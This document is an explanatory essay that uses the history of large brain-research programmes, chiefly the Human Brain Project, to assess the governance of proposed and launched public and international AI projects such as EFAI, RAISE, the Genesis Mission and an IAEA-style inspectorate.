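# What the big brain research projects teach about governing public and international AGI projects

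## The big brain projects and what each set out to do

Between 2005 and 2021, governments in Europe, the United States, Japan and China began five large programmes to simulate the brain, map it, or build better instruments for studying it. The most ambitious was the Human Brain Project (HBP), a European Union research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. It produced thousands of papers and an online research platform, but not the computer model of a human brain that its backers had promised. During the project, neuroscientists protested openly and the leadership changed.

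That history matters to people who now want governments to fund artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some want a public or international project to build AGI, and others want one for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend without causing serious harm. Either project would look much like the HBP from the outside, with a very hard scientific goal, a large public budget and many institutions that have to agree, which raises the question of whether it would go wrong in the same ways.

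### Neurons, maps and simulations

A neuron is a nerve cell. It collects signals from other neurons and, when enough arrive together, sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre called an axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. HBP researchers built a map of one region of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of Miryam Naddaf's 2023 article for Nature. That is about 8,000 synapses per neuron.

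A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in all or part of a brain. How hard it is to make depends on the resolution. Okano, Miyawaki and Kasai (2015), in *Brain/MINDS*, set out three levels for the Japanese programme they helped to lead. At the coarsest, a magnetic resonance scanner tracks how water moves along bundles of fibres, which reveals the main routes between regions. At the middle level, researchers inject tracers into the brain and follow the labelled axons under a light microscope. At the finest, they cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and reconstruct the individual cells and synapses. The programme studied the marmoset, a small monkey whose brain weighs about 8 grams. Even so, Okano and colleagues judged that they could not map the whole brain at the finest level in the time they had, and chose selected regions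 instead.

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces the activity of neurons and their connections. Besides the wiring, the modeller needs equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, some value for the strength of each synapse, and rules for how those strengths change with experience. A perfect connectome, or wiring map, would supply little of this. Not every simulation needs one, because a modeller can estimate the missing connections or leave out individual cells altogether. *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (Destexhe, 2021) describes whole-brain models in which each unit stands for the average activity of a tiny region. Some of them run on a laptop, while a cell-by-cell model of the same brain would need an extraordinary supercomputer and measurements that nobody has. Both count as simulating the brain, and a good part of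 the argument over the HBP arose because people had different kinds of simulation in mind.

### The five programmes

| Programme | Years | Who paid | Rough size | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain Project | 2005–2024 | Swiss federal government | One institute, for two decades | Detailed digital reconstruction and simulation of the mouse brain |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | EU (about two thirds), national and other sources | €607 million, 155 institutions | Computing infrastructure for brain research; a computer model of the human brain |
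| US BRAIN Initiative | From 2013 | US federal agencies | Separate grants from several agencies | New tools for observing the brain at work |
| Brain/MINDS | From 2014 | Japanese government | One central institute with affiliates; 15 years hoped for | Map of the marmoset brain, as a route to human brain disease |
| China Brain Project | From 2021 | Chinese government | One of the state's major science projects for 2030 | Brain science, brain disorders and brain-inspired computing |

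**Blue Brain Project.** Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, founded Blue Brain in 2005 and directed it until it closed at the end of 2024. IBM was its industrial partner. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* explains that Markram wanted to establish simulation as a branch of neuroscience alongside experiment, theory and clinical work. In a 2009 talk he went much further, saying he would build a digital human brain within ten years. Frégnac's *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021) treats this claim as the start of a worldwide shift towards large-scale brain research. The project later focused on the mouse brain. Its closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, defined success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains.

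**Human Brain Project.** The HBP began in October 2013 with Markram as director, and was much broader than Blue Brain. Destexhe, a founding member, recalls that it combined Markram's work with a series of earlier European projects on neuromorphic computing, the design of machines that work somewhat like networks of neurons. The HBP planned six computing platforms, for brain data, simulation, supercomputing, medical records, neuromorphic hardware and robots controlled by brain models. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries took part over the decade, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert panel's report for the European Commission. The platforms eventually merged into EBRAINS, the online collection of brain data, atlases and software that the HBP left behind.

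Official documents describe the HBP's goal differently. The original grant proposal, in the passage that Pipa and colleagues quote, aimed to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, uses much the same wording. Neither passage sets a date for a finished brain model. But the European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014), a staff document from the project's first year, gave the purpose as "building a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023", and listed a high-fidelity model of the whole mouse brain for 2021 and of the human brain for 2023. Destexhe complains that the media and careless critics mistook the cell-by-cell simulation for the whole project, when it made up perhaps 10 per cent of the budget and effort. He may well be right about the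 share, but the Commission, which funded the project, had itself named a model of the human brain as a goal and set a date for it.

Goal drift is a gradual change in what a project pursues, whether or not anyone openly decided on it. Any charge of goal drift against the HBP depends on the document used as the baseline, because the project moved far from its 2014 milestones but much less from its grant proposal.

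**US BRAIN Initiative.** President Obama launched the programme in 2013 to give scientists the tools for "a dynamic picture of the brain in action" (quoted in *Brain augmentation and neuroscience technologies*). No single institute directs it, and its funders include the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Okano and colleagues describe the arrangement as close to traditional neuroscience, in which individual investigators propose their own research. The initiative did not promise to build a brain. "Big science is not always about moonshots," John Ngai, who directed the initiative at the National Institutes of Health, said in Naddaf's article. The programme was due to continue until 2026.

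Japan's **Brain/MINDS** (Brain Mapping by Integrated Neurotechnologies for Disease Studies) started in June 2014. It centres on the marmoset because it has a more human-like frontal lobe than a mouse, a brain small enough to study thoroughly, and genes that researchers know how to modify. One group maps the marmoset brain, a second develops the instruments, and a third works with human patients. The first two are mostly at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute and two universities, while the clinical group is spread more widely. Japan hoped to run the programme for 15 years in total.

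**China Brain Project.** According to *Computational neuroscience*, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, approved the project as one of its Innovation 2030 major science and technology projects. Work began in 2021. The official name, "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Intelligence Technology", covers both neuroscience and computing. The project also has programmes for large studies on diagnosing and treating brain disorders, according to *A call for international research on COVID-19-induced brain dysfunctions*.

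A megaproject is a single programme that costs hundreds of millions or more and runs for many years across many institutions. The HBP fits that definition. Blue Brain belonged to one institute, and the BRAIN Initiative is closer to a collection of separate grants under one name. So the problems that the HBP had and the BRAIN Initiative avoided may have come more from the HBP's size and central direction than from the difficulty of studying the brain.

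### How an EU flagship works

The HBP was a Flagship, the European Commission's label for a ten-year research programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The Commission, the EU's executive, manages the EU's research funds and chose the first Flagships through a contest. *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. A call in 2010 drew 21 eligible proposals. Six entered a pilot stage and received about €1.5 million each to develop a full plan, and a panel of 25 experts then judged the results. *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (European Commission, 2013) announced the two winners, the HBP and the Graphene Flagship, and a billion euros for each. The Graphene Flagship was to find industrial uses for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

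The Commission could guarantee only part of that billion. It funded each Flagship's Core Project and hoped that national governments and private funders would pay for the Partnering Projects, which were separate pieces of related research. It expected each of these two parts to come to about €500 million.

A consortium of universities, research institutes and companies carried out the HBP's Core Project. EPFL was the coordinating institution, which in an EU grant deals with the Commission on behalf of the other partners and passes on their shares of the money. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, points out that EPFL was outside the EU and already managing Blue Brain, and he sees a possible conflict of interest there. The consortium had 112 partners in 24 countries at the start and 117 in 19 countries three years later. Amunts, Ebell and colleagues (2016), in *The Human Brain Project*,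 describe each new grant as a chance to bring in partners with missing skills or drop those who had not contributed as expected.

The Commission awarded a new grant roughly every two years because its budget rules did not let it commit ten years of money at once. It therefore used two layers of contract. A Framework Partnership Agreement, signed in 2015, set the long-term plan and each side's responsibilities. The money came through shorter grants, each of which required the consortium to write a new proposal and pass a review. The size of each grant depended on the quality of the proposal, the project's performance and the EU funds available that year.

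The HBP's first grant, for a 30-month "ramp-up", was €54 million. *State of Play of Flagships* (2017), from FLAG-ERA, a network of national research funders, lists the rest as planned that year: €89 million and €88 million for two two-year phases, €150 million for a final three-year phase, and €25 million for a separate computing project. With the first grant, these total €406 million, which is also Naddaf's figure for the EU's share of the HBP's €607 million. The grants do not add up to the full €607 million, all of which Pipa and colleagues describe as EU funding.

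Between grants, the Commission had outside experts review progress, and the consortium reported on key performance indicators (KPIs), numbers chosen in advance to track whether a project is delivering. The Commission suggested KPIs such as the number of publications, patents, doctoral students and new companies.

The Commission planned three more bodies above the consortium to oversee its work: a board for the Commission's own dealings with each Flagship, a Board of Funders for the countries that paid, and an open forum for everyone involved. In September 2014, almost a year after the HBP had started work, the Commission described this framework as still preliminary. When Carrozza and colleagues reported in 2017, only the Board of Funders formally existed, although the scientists had begun spending long before.

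### When a failure carries over

A failure in the HBP carries over to an AGI project only if the conditions that caused it are also present there. So one has to find the cause of each failure first, and then look for that cause in how an AGI project would get its money, choose its leaders and set its goals.

The two-year grants came from the Commission's budget rules, not neuroscience, so an AGI laboratory that relied on the same kind of EU grant would face the same short funding periods and whatever harm they did. A laboratory with guaranteed contributions from its member states would not. The brain projects also lacked measurements, as nobody has a full record of the connections in a human brain. The developers of an AI system can read every number in its network. They may not understand what the numbers do, but a failure caused purely by missing data should not recur.

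The Graphene Flagship is a useful control for the HBP because it won the same contest, started in the same month and also drew its core funding from the Commission. Frégnac, citing the Graphene Flagship's final report, says it delivered 60 to 70 per cent of the specific applications it had promised. He attributes this to its being a technology project organised along industrial lines from the outset, whereas the HBP pursued a much less defined goal. If he is right, the Flagship format alone was not enough to make a project fail, and an AGI project that borrowed the format would be in danger only if its goal were also poorly defined.

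The test is weakest at diagnosing what went wrong in the HBP, because there was only one such project and its participants disagree about the causes. If a failure came from Markram's personality, an AGI project can avoid it by appointing someone else, but a new director would change little if the failure came from rules that let a few directors overrule their partners.

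## The public and international AI projects now proposed or under way

Governments and researchers have proposed or started public AI projects with three different purposes. Some would build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Others would do AI safety research. The rest give scientists AI tools for research in fields such as medicine and materials. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the standard example of countries sharing the cost of a facility that none could easily afford alone. Politicians and advocates have applied the popular label "CERN for AI" to laboratories, grant schemes and computing centres, so it does little to distinguish projects by purpose.

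The brain precedents apply to some of these projects more than others. Critics could judge the HBP against its promise to model the human brain, and they could judge a laboratory that promised AGI in the same way. A programme that lends computing time to biologists promises much less. It is harder to say how well the precedents apply to a safety project, because even excellent methods do no good until the companies with the strongest systems adopt them.

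### The laboratory that CFG designed

In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a detailed design for a European laboratory for "trustworthy general-purpose AI". The laboratory would have four areas of work: studying interpretability (what happens inside an AI system) and reliability, scaling up promising approaches, developing applications for problems such as climate change, and working on hardware. The design combines frontier development with safety research because, CFG argues, nobody yet knows how to make very advanced systems safe, and Europe will have little influence over such systems if it builds none.

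CFG's proposed research structure borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. In an ARPA-style agency, a programme director chooses a problem, hires outside teams to work on it and has wide freedom in spending the money. CFG would add in-house teams for work that needs tight security or a fast exchange of ideas. The HBP had no such teams, since its researchers stayed at their own universities and institutes.

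Three boards would oversee this work. A Member Representative Board, made up of the member countries, would guard the mission and keep ultimate control. Two independent expert boards, one for Mission Alignment and one for Scaling and Deployment, would check the work against the institution's goals and values and publish their feedback. This would directly address goal drift, because people outside the management would be responsible for comparing the research with the mission. But the experts could only advise, so they could object but not stop the member countries from choosing a more exciting goal. In the HBP's case, it was the funder that had set the project's deadline.

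The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. More could join later in tiers, which are meant to protect sensitive technology. Petropoulos and colleagues favour establishing the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU sets up under its treaties to run research with outside partners. They think this would make the laboratory publicly accountable and still leave it free to act like a start-up.

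CFG estimated that the laboratory would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years. At that rate, it would spend as much as the entire HBP cost in about three weeks. Most of the money would come from the EU, the member countries and private partners. Licensing fees and rent from spare computing capacity would provide more, but the laboratory couldn't rely on either until it had something to license or rent out.

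In the blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues thank Paweł Świeboda, the HBP's last director-general and by then a senior fellow in neurotechnology at CFG, for input or feedback. So at least one person consulted on the blueprint knew from the inside how such a project can go wrong, although we can't tell from the acknowledgement what he advised.

### A world monopoly, a pooled effort or a safety project

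Some proposals extend beyond Europe. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the world's only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on advanced AI development by anyone else, allow narrow AI systems and share the benefits among themselves. The proposal was meant to reduce the risk that a race to develop AI would produce a system nobody could control. It explicitly left open whether governments would agree to such a ban.

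An HBP-style failure would do more damage under MAGIC. A neuroscientist who thought Markram's approach was mistaken could apply for a different grant and publish results that proved the point. Under MAGIC, an AI researcher with a better idea could lawfully try it only inside the consortium. A monopoly therefore needs stronger internal means of dissent than the HBP did, in addition to whatever security it has.

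Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI and whom CFG also thanks, has argued for a less drastic version, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI safely, securely and in the general interest. Including the companies would bring in the people and chips that CFG's laboratory would mostly lack at the start. It would also give the companies a say in what the project does.

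*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four possible institutions with separate roles. One would build expert consensus on what AI can do and what risks it brings, one would set standards and monitor compliance, and one would develop frontier AI and spread access to it. The fourth, the AI Safety Project, would do only safety research. It would be modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, and would have substantial computing power, engineers and, by agreement with AI companies, access to their most advanced models.

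Ho and colleagues warned that companies might refuse access to protect their secrets, and that a safety project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where their work has the most direct effect. Neither problem has a close parallel in the HBP, whose researchers needed no rival's permission to study a brain. The AI Safety Project has an advantage over a frontier laboratory because it need not announce a finished product by a certain date. It could state its aims as a list of research problems, much as the US BRAIN Initiative promised tools rather than a finished brain.

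### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It will build an open, non-profit research laboratory and start with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Founding private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years.

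The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over the five years. If the countries deliver it, this contribution in kind may therefore matter as much as the cash.

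EFAI's mission is less clear than its funding. The Élysée says that EFAI will take on research "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and too demanding for university laboratories. It also wants EFAI to keep talented researchers in Europe, practise open science, produce new start-ups and make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Press accounts emphasised different goals. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, while Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* mentions only a collaboration to foster start-ups.

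These aims can conflict. A laboratory could spin off ten good companies, and so meet one aim, but lose its best people in the process and never train a competitive model. The HBP also began with aims that could conflict. EFAI still has time to choose among its aims, since Telecompaper reports that it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI looks like the outcome of an earlier plan, the European Frontier AI Initiative, which was also a public-private non-profit involving France, Germany and the Commission. CFG welcomed that plan in *Frontier AI initiative*; at that point, the launch was due in the first quarter of 2026. But funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. In July, the OECD's register of AI policies listed the plan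 as part of the Commission's wider strategy for getting AI into use (*Frontier AI Initiative*, 2026). If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it launched at least eight months late.

The early research priorities were agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), physical AI such as robots, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. EFAI's launch text also mentions going beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. That is a reasonable choice for a laboratory of this size. CFG, citing the research group Epoch AI, warns that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and that the cost of developing one grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate the cost would rise about twelvefold in two years, and EFAI's budget would cover a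 smaller share of it every year.

EFAI is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), and the Commission has promised to speed up the approval. *Italy, France, Germany and Netherlands launch EU consortium* (2025), an Italian government announcement about a different EDIC, describes EDICs as a way for EU countries to build and run digital infrastructure together through a body with its own legal personality and governance.

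That other consortium, the Digital Commons EDIC for open-source software, gives some idea of how EFAI might work. Its highest body is a general assembly of the founding countries, which unanimously approved the director, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). Later countries joined as observers. Its five founders are also founders of EFAI, and the other two EFAI countries, Finland and Poland, are among the observers.

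EFAI also has an advisory committee. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member. If EFAI copies the Digital Commons model, seven governments will choose the director and the committee will advise. It will be hard to decide what role to give the companies, which are putting in €800 million and will probably want a say. CFG had urged the founders to mix technical and political people on the board and to move away from decisions by consensus, which it blames for trouble in earlier European ventures. Seven governments of equal standing may find it difficult to give up consensus.

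### RAISE and the Genesis Mission

The EU's main programme for AI in science is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It began as a pilot in November 2025, with about €107 million in grant calls. The Commission created RAISE in response to a promise by its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to pool Europe's AI research resources as CERN had done for physics. The pooling is mostly nominal, because RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates researchers at their existing institutions.

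In October 2026 the Commission added a scheme for donations in kind. Companies and foundations can offer AI models, computing capacity, software licences, data or training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The first donors included the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind. Each donor has to pledge lasting support for science beyond its direct commercial interests. That pledge would be hard to enforce against a company whose free software also wins it customers.

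Critics have rightly said that RAISE is no CERN. CERN has its own site and machines, and its member states owe annual contributions under a treaty, whereas RAISE has grant calls and pledges. The comparison was unfortunate for the Commission, because RAISE is ordinary as a research programme and may do its job well. CFG gives RAISE the modest role of coordinating and better equipping Europe's existing researchers, and leaves sensitive frontier research to a separate laboratory.

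The American counterpart is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and plans to connect its 17 national laboratories and its supercomputers, some of which are among the world's fastest, with federal scientific data and AI models in one platform. The stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were donating $2.4 billion in AI credits to the project, according to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026).

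A credit is the right to use a company's product up to a certain value, usually at the company's own prices. Credits can't pay salaries or build laboratories, so $2.4 billion in credits is not equivalent to a $2.4 billion research budget. Still, unlike RAISE and the HBP, Genesis has a single department that owns most of the machines and employs or contracts many of the people, so it shouldn't need to negotiate with a hundred partners before changing course. Its weak point is its goal of doubling productivity. Scientists have no agreed way to measure this, so in ten years both supporters and critics will be able to find figures that back their view.

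### What Europe asked for and what it got

EFAI is the nearest thing to the laboratory that CFG had in mind, and the two differ most in size.

| | CFG blueprint, 2025 | EFAI at its launch, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, from basic research to large systems | Long-term AI research, talent and start-ups in Europe |
| Members | EU and EEA countries, plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU countries, with the Commission |
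| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | More than €1 billion to start, plus public computing time |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | EDIC, awaiting approval |
| Control | Board of member countries, with two independent expert boards | Probably an assembly of member countries; an advisory committee |

The blueprint asked for about thirty times as much money. In cash terms, EFAI has a budget close to the one planned for the HBP, though EFAI's private partners have committed for five years, half the HBP's lifetime. The similar budget makes the HBP a better guide to EFAI than to the laboratory that CFG wanted. EFAI would also avoid the HBP's short grant cycle if the promises are kept.

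In February 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced a fund for four AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training advanced models, and described the partnership behind them as "akin to a CERN for AI". By July 2026 this had grown into a €30 billion call for up to seven gigafactories, a sum close to CFG's figure. But only about €1 billion of that was committed, and the chips would still be American, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The gigafactories also have no research mission. CFG had made a similar complaint about the earlier, smaller AI Factories, which in its view lacked the scale, research strategy and governance for frontier work.

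Germany is trying a contest as well as a laboratory. Its innovation agency, SPRIND, set aside €125 million for up to ten teams to build frontier AI laboratories over 24 months, according to the OECD. SPRIND pays each team in stages, up to €27 million, and as many as three winners should then be able to raise €1 billion each. If three teams got the maximum, the other seven would share €44 million, or about €6 million each. SPRIND can drop a team after seeing some of its work, whereas the Commission chose the HBP on a written plan, and a team that fails will have cost very little by the standards of frontier AI.

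The campaign for something bigger continues. In October 2026 a coalition of European scientists and entrepreneurs asked EU leaders for more AI investment and for "flagship institutions" to attract talent. Their open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), targets the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 and warns that anything left out of it will not exist before 2035. The deadline is real enough, but it also pressures everyone with a plan to make that plan sound as large and certain as possible before the negotiations end.

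### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Another group of proposals is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need a similar agency for superintelligence. This agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. They also suggested that governments might set up a joint project.

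The argument for putting inspectors first is that a public laboratory has no authority over anyone else. If the most dangerous systems come from private companies, a European laboratory with a thirtieth of the funding sought for it will not make those systems safer just by existing, and it may add another competitor to the race. An inspectorate needs access, competent staff and the power to penalize companies that refuse to cooperate, but it doesn't need to be ahead of them in building AI.

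In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, according to whether they regulated AI to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified ones, so a country that stayed outside would lose trade. Each government would continue to supervise its own companies.

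AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it. AI inspectors could count chips, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a model is safe, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy. They would need tests that researchers have only partly developed, which is a good argument for having an AI Safety Project alongside the inspectorate. An inspectorate would probably avoid most of the HBP's problems, since it makes no scientific promises and has no grants to divide among partners. It would face the usual risks of a regulator, above all that it would rely on information from the companies it inspects.

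## How competing for funds rewarded promises that could not be kept

In May 2006, when Blue Brain was about a year old, Henry Markram told an audience in Boston that the project was "probably going to outlive all of us". He said an accurate software copy of the human brain "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. His team would begin with a single column of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. He expected that column to take up to two more years.

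Three years later, on 22 July 2009, he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that a whole human brain could be simulated. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if it worked, he would send the conference a hologram to talk to. On the tenth anniversary of the talk, Orbiter (2019) reported that he "did not succeed."

A rough calculation, which anyone could have done in 2009 without taking a view on the biology, shows how much he had promised. Blue Brain's first reconstruction of the column, made in 2008, had about 10,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, 8.6 million times as many, so the model would have had to double in size every five months for ten years. The fastest supercomputers of the period improved roughly a thousandfold in a decade, and Blue Brain's model grew at about that rate. By 2019 it had 10 million neurons, according to *In Silico*, a documentary that Noah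 Hutton filmed at the project over ten years (transcript in Film Platform, 2024).

Eilif Muller, one of Blue Brain's scientists, later told Hutton that Markram's ten-year promise had depended on getting enough money. Hutton did not remember Markram mentioning money in the talk. The European Commission was about to offer a large amount of funding.

### The contest and the award

The Commission started designing the Flagship competition in 2009 and opened it in 2010, so Markram probably didn't invent his ten-year promise to win it. He already had the kind of promise the Commission was looking for. Stefan Theil's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, in Scientific American, describes how the Commission wanted showcase projects that would help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. Christoph Ebell, the HBP's executive director by the time Theil wrote, said that Markram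 "told them exactly what they wanted to hear".

Ebell also said the promises grew through what he called a feedback loop. Somebody in a meeting asks for a more exciting version of the text, the next draft promises more, and soon everyone is repeating the bigger promise, including the scientists. He thought the size of the prize made this loop very effective.

The other finalists were ambitious too. One consortium wanted to simulate the world's societies and economies. Others proposed robot companions, computer models of individual patients, and self-powered sensors to monitor the wearer's health. A plan for better brain databases would have looked unambitious next to these, although databases and software are much of what the HBP eventually delivered.

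The jury had to compare proposals on brains, robots and graphene, so most of its 25 members inevitably came from outside the field of any given proposal. Theil reports that it included at least one neuroscientist. The Commission kept the names secret even after the decision, to protect the experts' careers. That is a fair reason for secrecy during a contest, but the secrecy meant that neuroscientists couldn't find out who had judged the claim they most doubted, or on what grounds.

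The HBP and the Graphene Flagship won in January 2013. Many of the HBP's scientists didn't believe its headline promise. Frégnac, who took part in the project's first phase, writes that most participants were convinced from the start that a complete digital human brain was unlikely within ten years. He adds that to most of them delivery was probably not mandatory, since Flagships were meant to be blue-sky projects at the limits of what was feasible. No survey backs this up, and he wrote it in 2023, after the outcome was known. But Eilon Vaadia, a neuroscientist at the Hebrew University, told Theil much the same in 2015: "None of us believe that what he's promised can be done."

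Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not in the HBP, doubts that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal", as he told Miryam Naddaf for the article that Scientific American reprinted. If he is right, the promise helped the HBP win its funding in 2013 but caused trouble afterwards because the project was held to it.

### How honest bidders come to promise too much

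A contest can select inflated promises even if nobody lies. Suppose six projects compete for two prizes and each would deliver results worth 100. The bidders don't know this, so each makes an honest estimate. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 70 and 130. The jury believes the estimates and picks the two highest.

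Suppose six teams bid for funding, and each project would deliver a benefit of 100. Their estimates of that benefit are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and the funder picks the two highest. On average, the highest estimate is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest is 0.64, so the two winners claim about 129 on average and deliver 100. The funder is disappointed even though every bidder was honest and the six estimates were right on average.

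Economists call this the winner's curse. In 1971, three engineers at an American oil company reported that the firm that won an auction for drilling rights was usually the one that had most overestimated how much oil was there.

| Contest for two prizes | Winners' average claim | What they deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal projects, error of 30 | 129 | 100 |
| 21 equal projects, error of 30 | 150 | 100 |
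| Six equal projects, error of 10 | 110 | 100 |
| Six projects whose true worth also varies by 30, error of 30 | 140 | 120 |

The row with 21 projects matches the size of the original Flagship call. A larger field gives the jury more choice, but also more chances to pick a project whose claims are mistaken. The last row is the most realistic, because real projects differ in quality. The contest does some good there, since the winners deliver 20 more than the average project would have, but they still deliver 20 less than they claimed.

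A jury that knows this can correct for it. If true worth and error vary equally, as in the last row, the jury should expect half of any excess over the average of 100 to be error, and so read a claim of 140 as 120. In general, the share of the excess it should keep is the variance in true worth divided by the total variance in the claims. When the projects are all equal, that share is zero, and choosing by claims is no better than drawing lots. But the correction depends on knowing how wrong such claims usually are, and in 2013 there were no earlier Flagships to learn from.

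The HBP's jury did not score bids on a single number, and a bid can win because of its team or industrial partners. The example shows only that the Commission should have expected less than the winners promised, even if it had believed they were sincere.

### How bidders exaggerate on purpose

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, argues that promoters often knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. He calls this strategic misrepresentation and thinks honest error explains too little of the gap between forecasts and results. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine out of ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads. A later study of passenger forecasts found that new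 railways carried about half the expected traffic. In a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg reported that of some 16,000 projects of many kinds, only one in 200 met its budget, deadline and promised benefits.

The HBP received less money than it had hoped for and didn't overrun its budget, so the shortfall in railway passengers is a closer parallel than cost overruns are. A research consortium with a fixed grant has little reason to understate its costs, so any exaggeration is in the results it promises.

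Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had two reasons for suspecting that the errors were deliberate. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, and forecasters should improve with practice, but the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. In 2013 the transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau replied that selection alone can produce the lopsided record. Governments mostly build the projects that looked good on paper, and these disproportionately have flattering forecasts, as in the example of the six bidders. Selection would keep producing overruns even if forecasters were unbiased, so the lack of improvement is also weaker evidence of intent.

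Selection would explain the winners' shortfall if the losing bidders' forecasts were right on average, but not if the losers had inflated theirs too. Nobody can check this for the Flagship contest, because the losing consortia never got the money to carry out their plans.

If five of the bidders in the earlier example of six equal projects deliberately add 50 to their honest estimates, the sixth bidder's chance of winning a prize falls from one in three to about 3 per cent. Scientists who have watched this happen will either inflate their next bid or stop applying. A jury that responds by discounting all claims equally makes things worse for the honest bidder.

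Markram probably wasn't exaggerating on purpose. During the crisis of 2014, with critics attacking the project for overpromising, he told Hutton that his team would have an exquisitely detailed mouse brain in four years and that the human brain would follow. "I have to tone down the message," he said. He seems to have claimed less in public than he believed in private, which is the opposite of what a cynical promoter does. But he also used dates to motivate people. "You have to put an urgency onto something," he said in a later scene, and he accepted that the work might take a year longer. In another scene, he and his colleagues seem to negotiate a date rather than estimate one, haggling over whether to name 2030 or 2050 until one of them offers 2040 as a compromise.

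Flyvbjerg's description fits the people around Markram better than it fits him. If Frégnac is right, many participants signed up for a promise they thought would fail. By Markram's account, when he asked his opponents why they had joined a project they disagreed with, they said they had hoped to change it from inside. The Commission had its own reasons to like the bigger promise. Most of these people didn't have to lie, only to leave the headline promise uncorrected while funding was being decided.

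### The defence of bold goals

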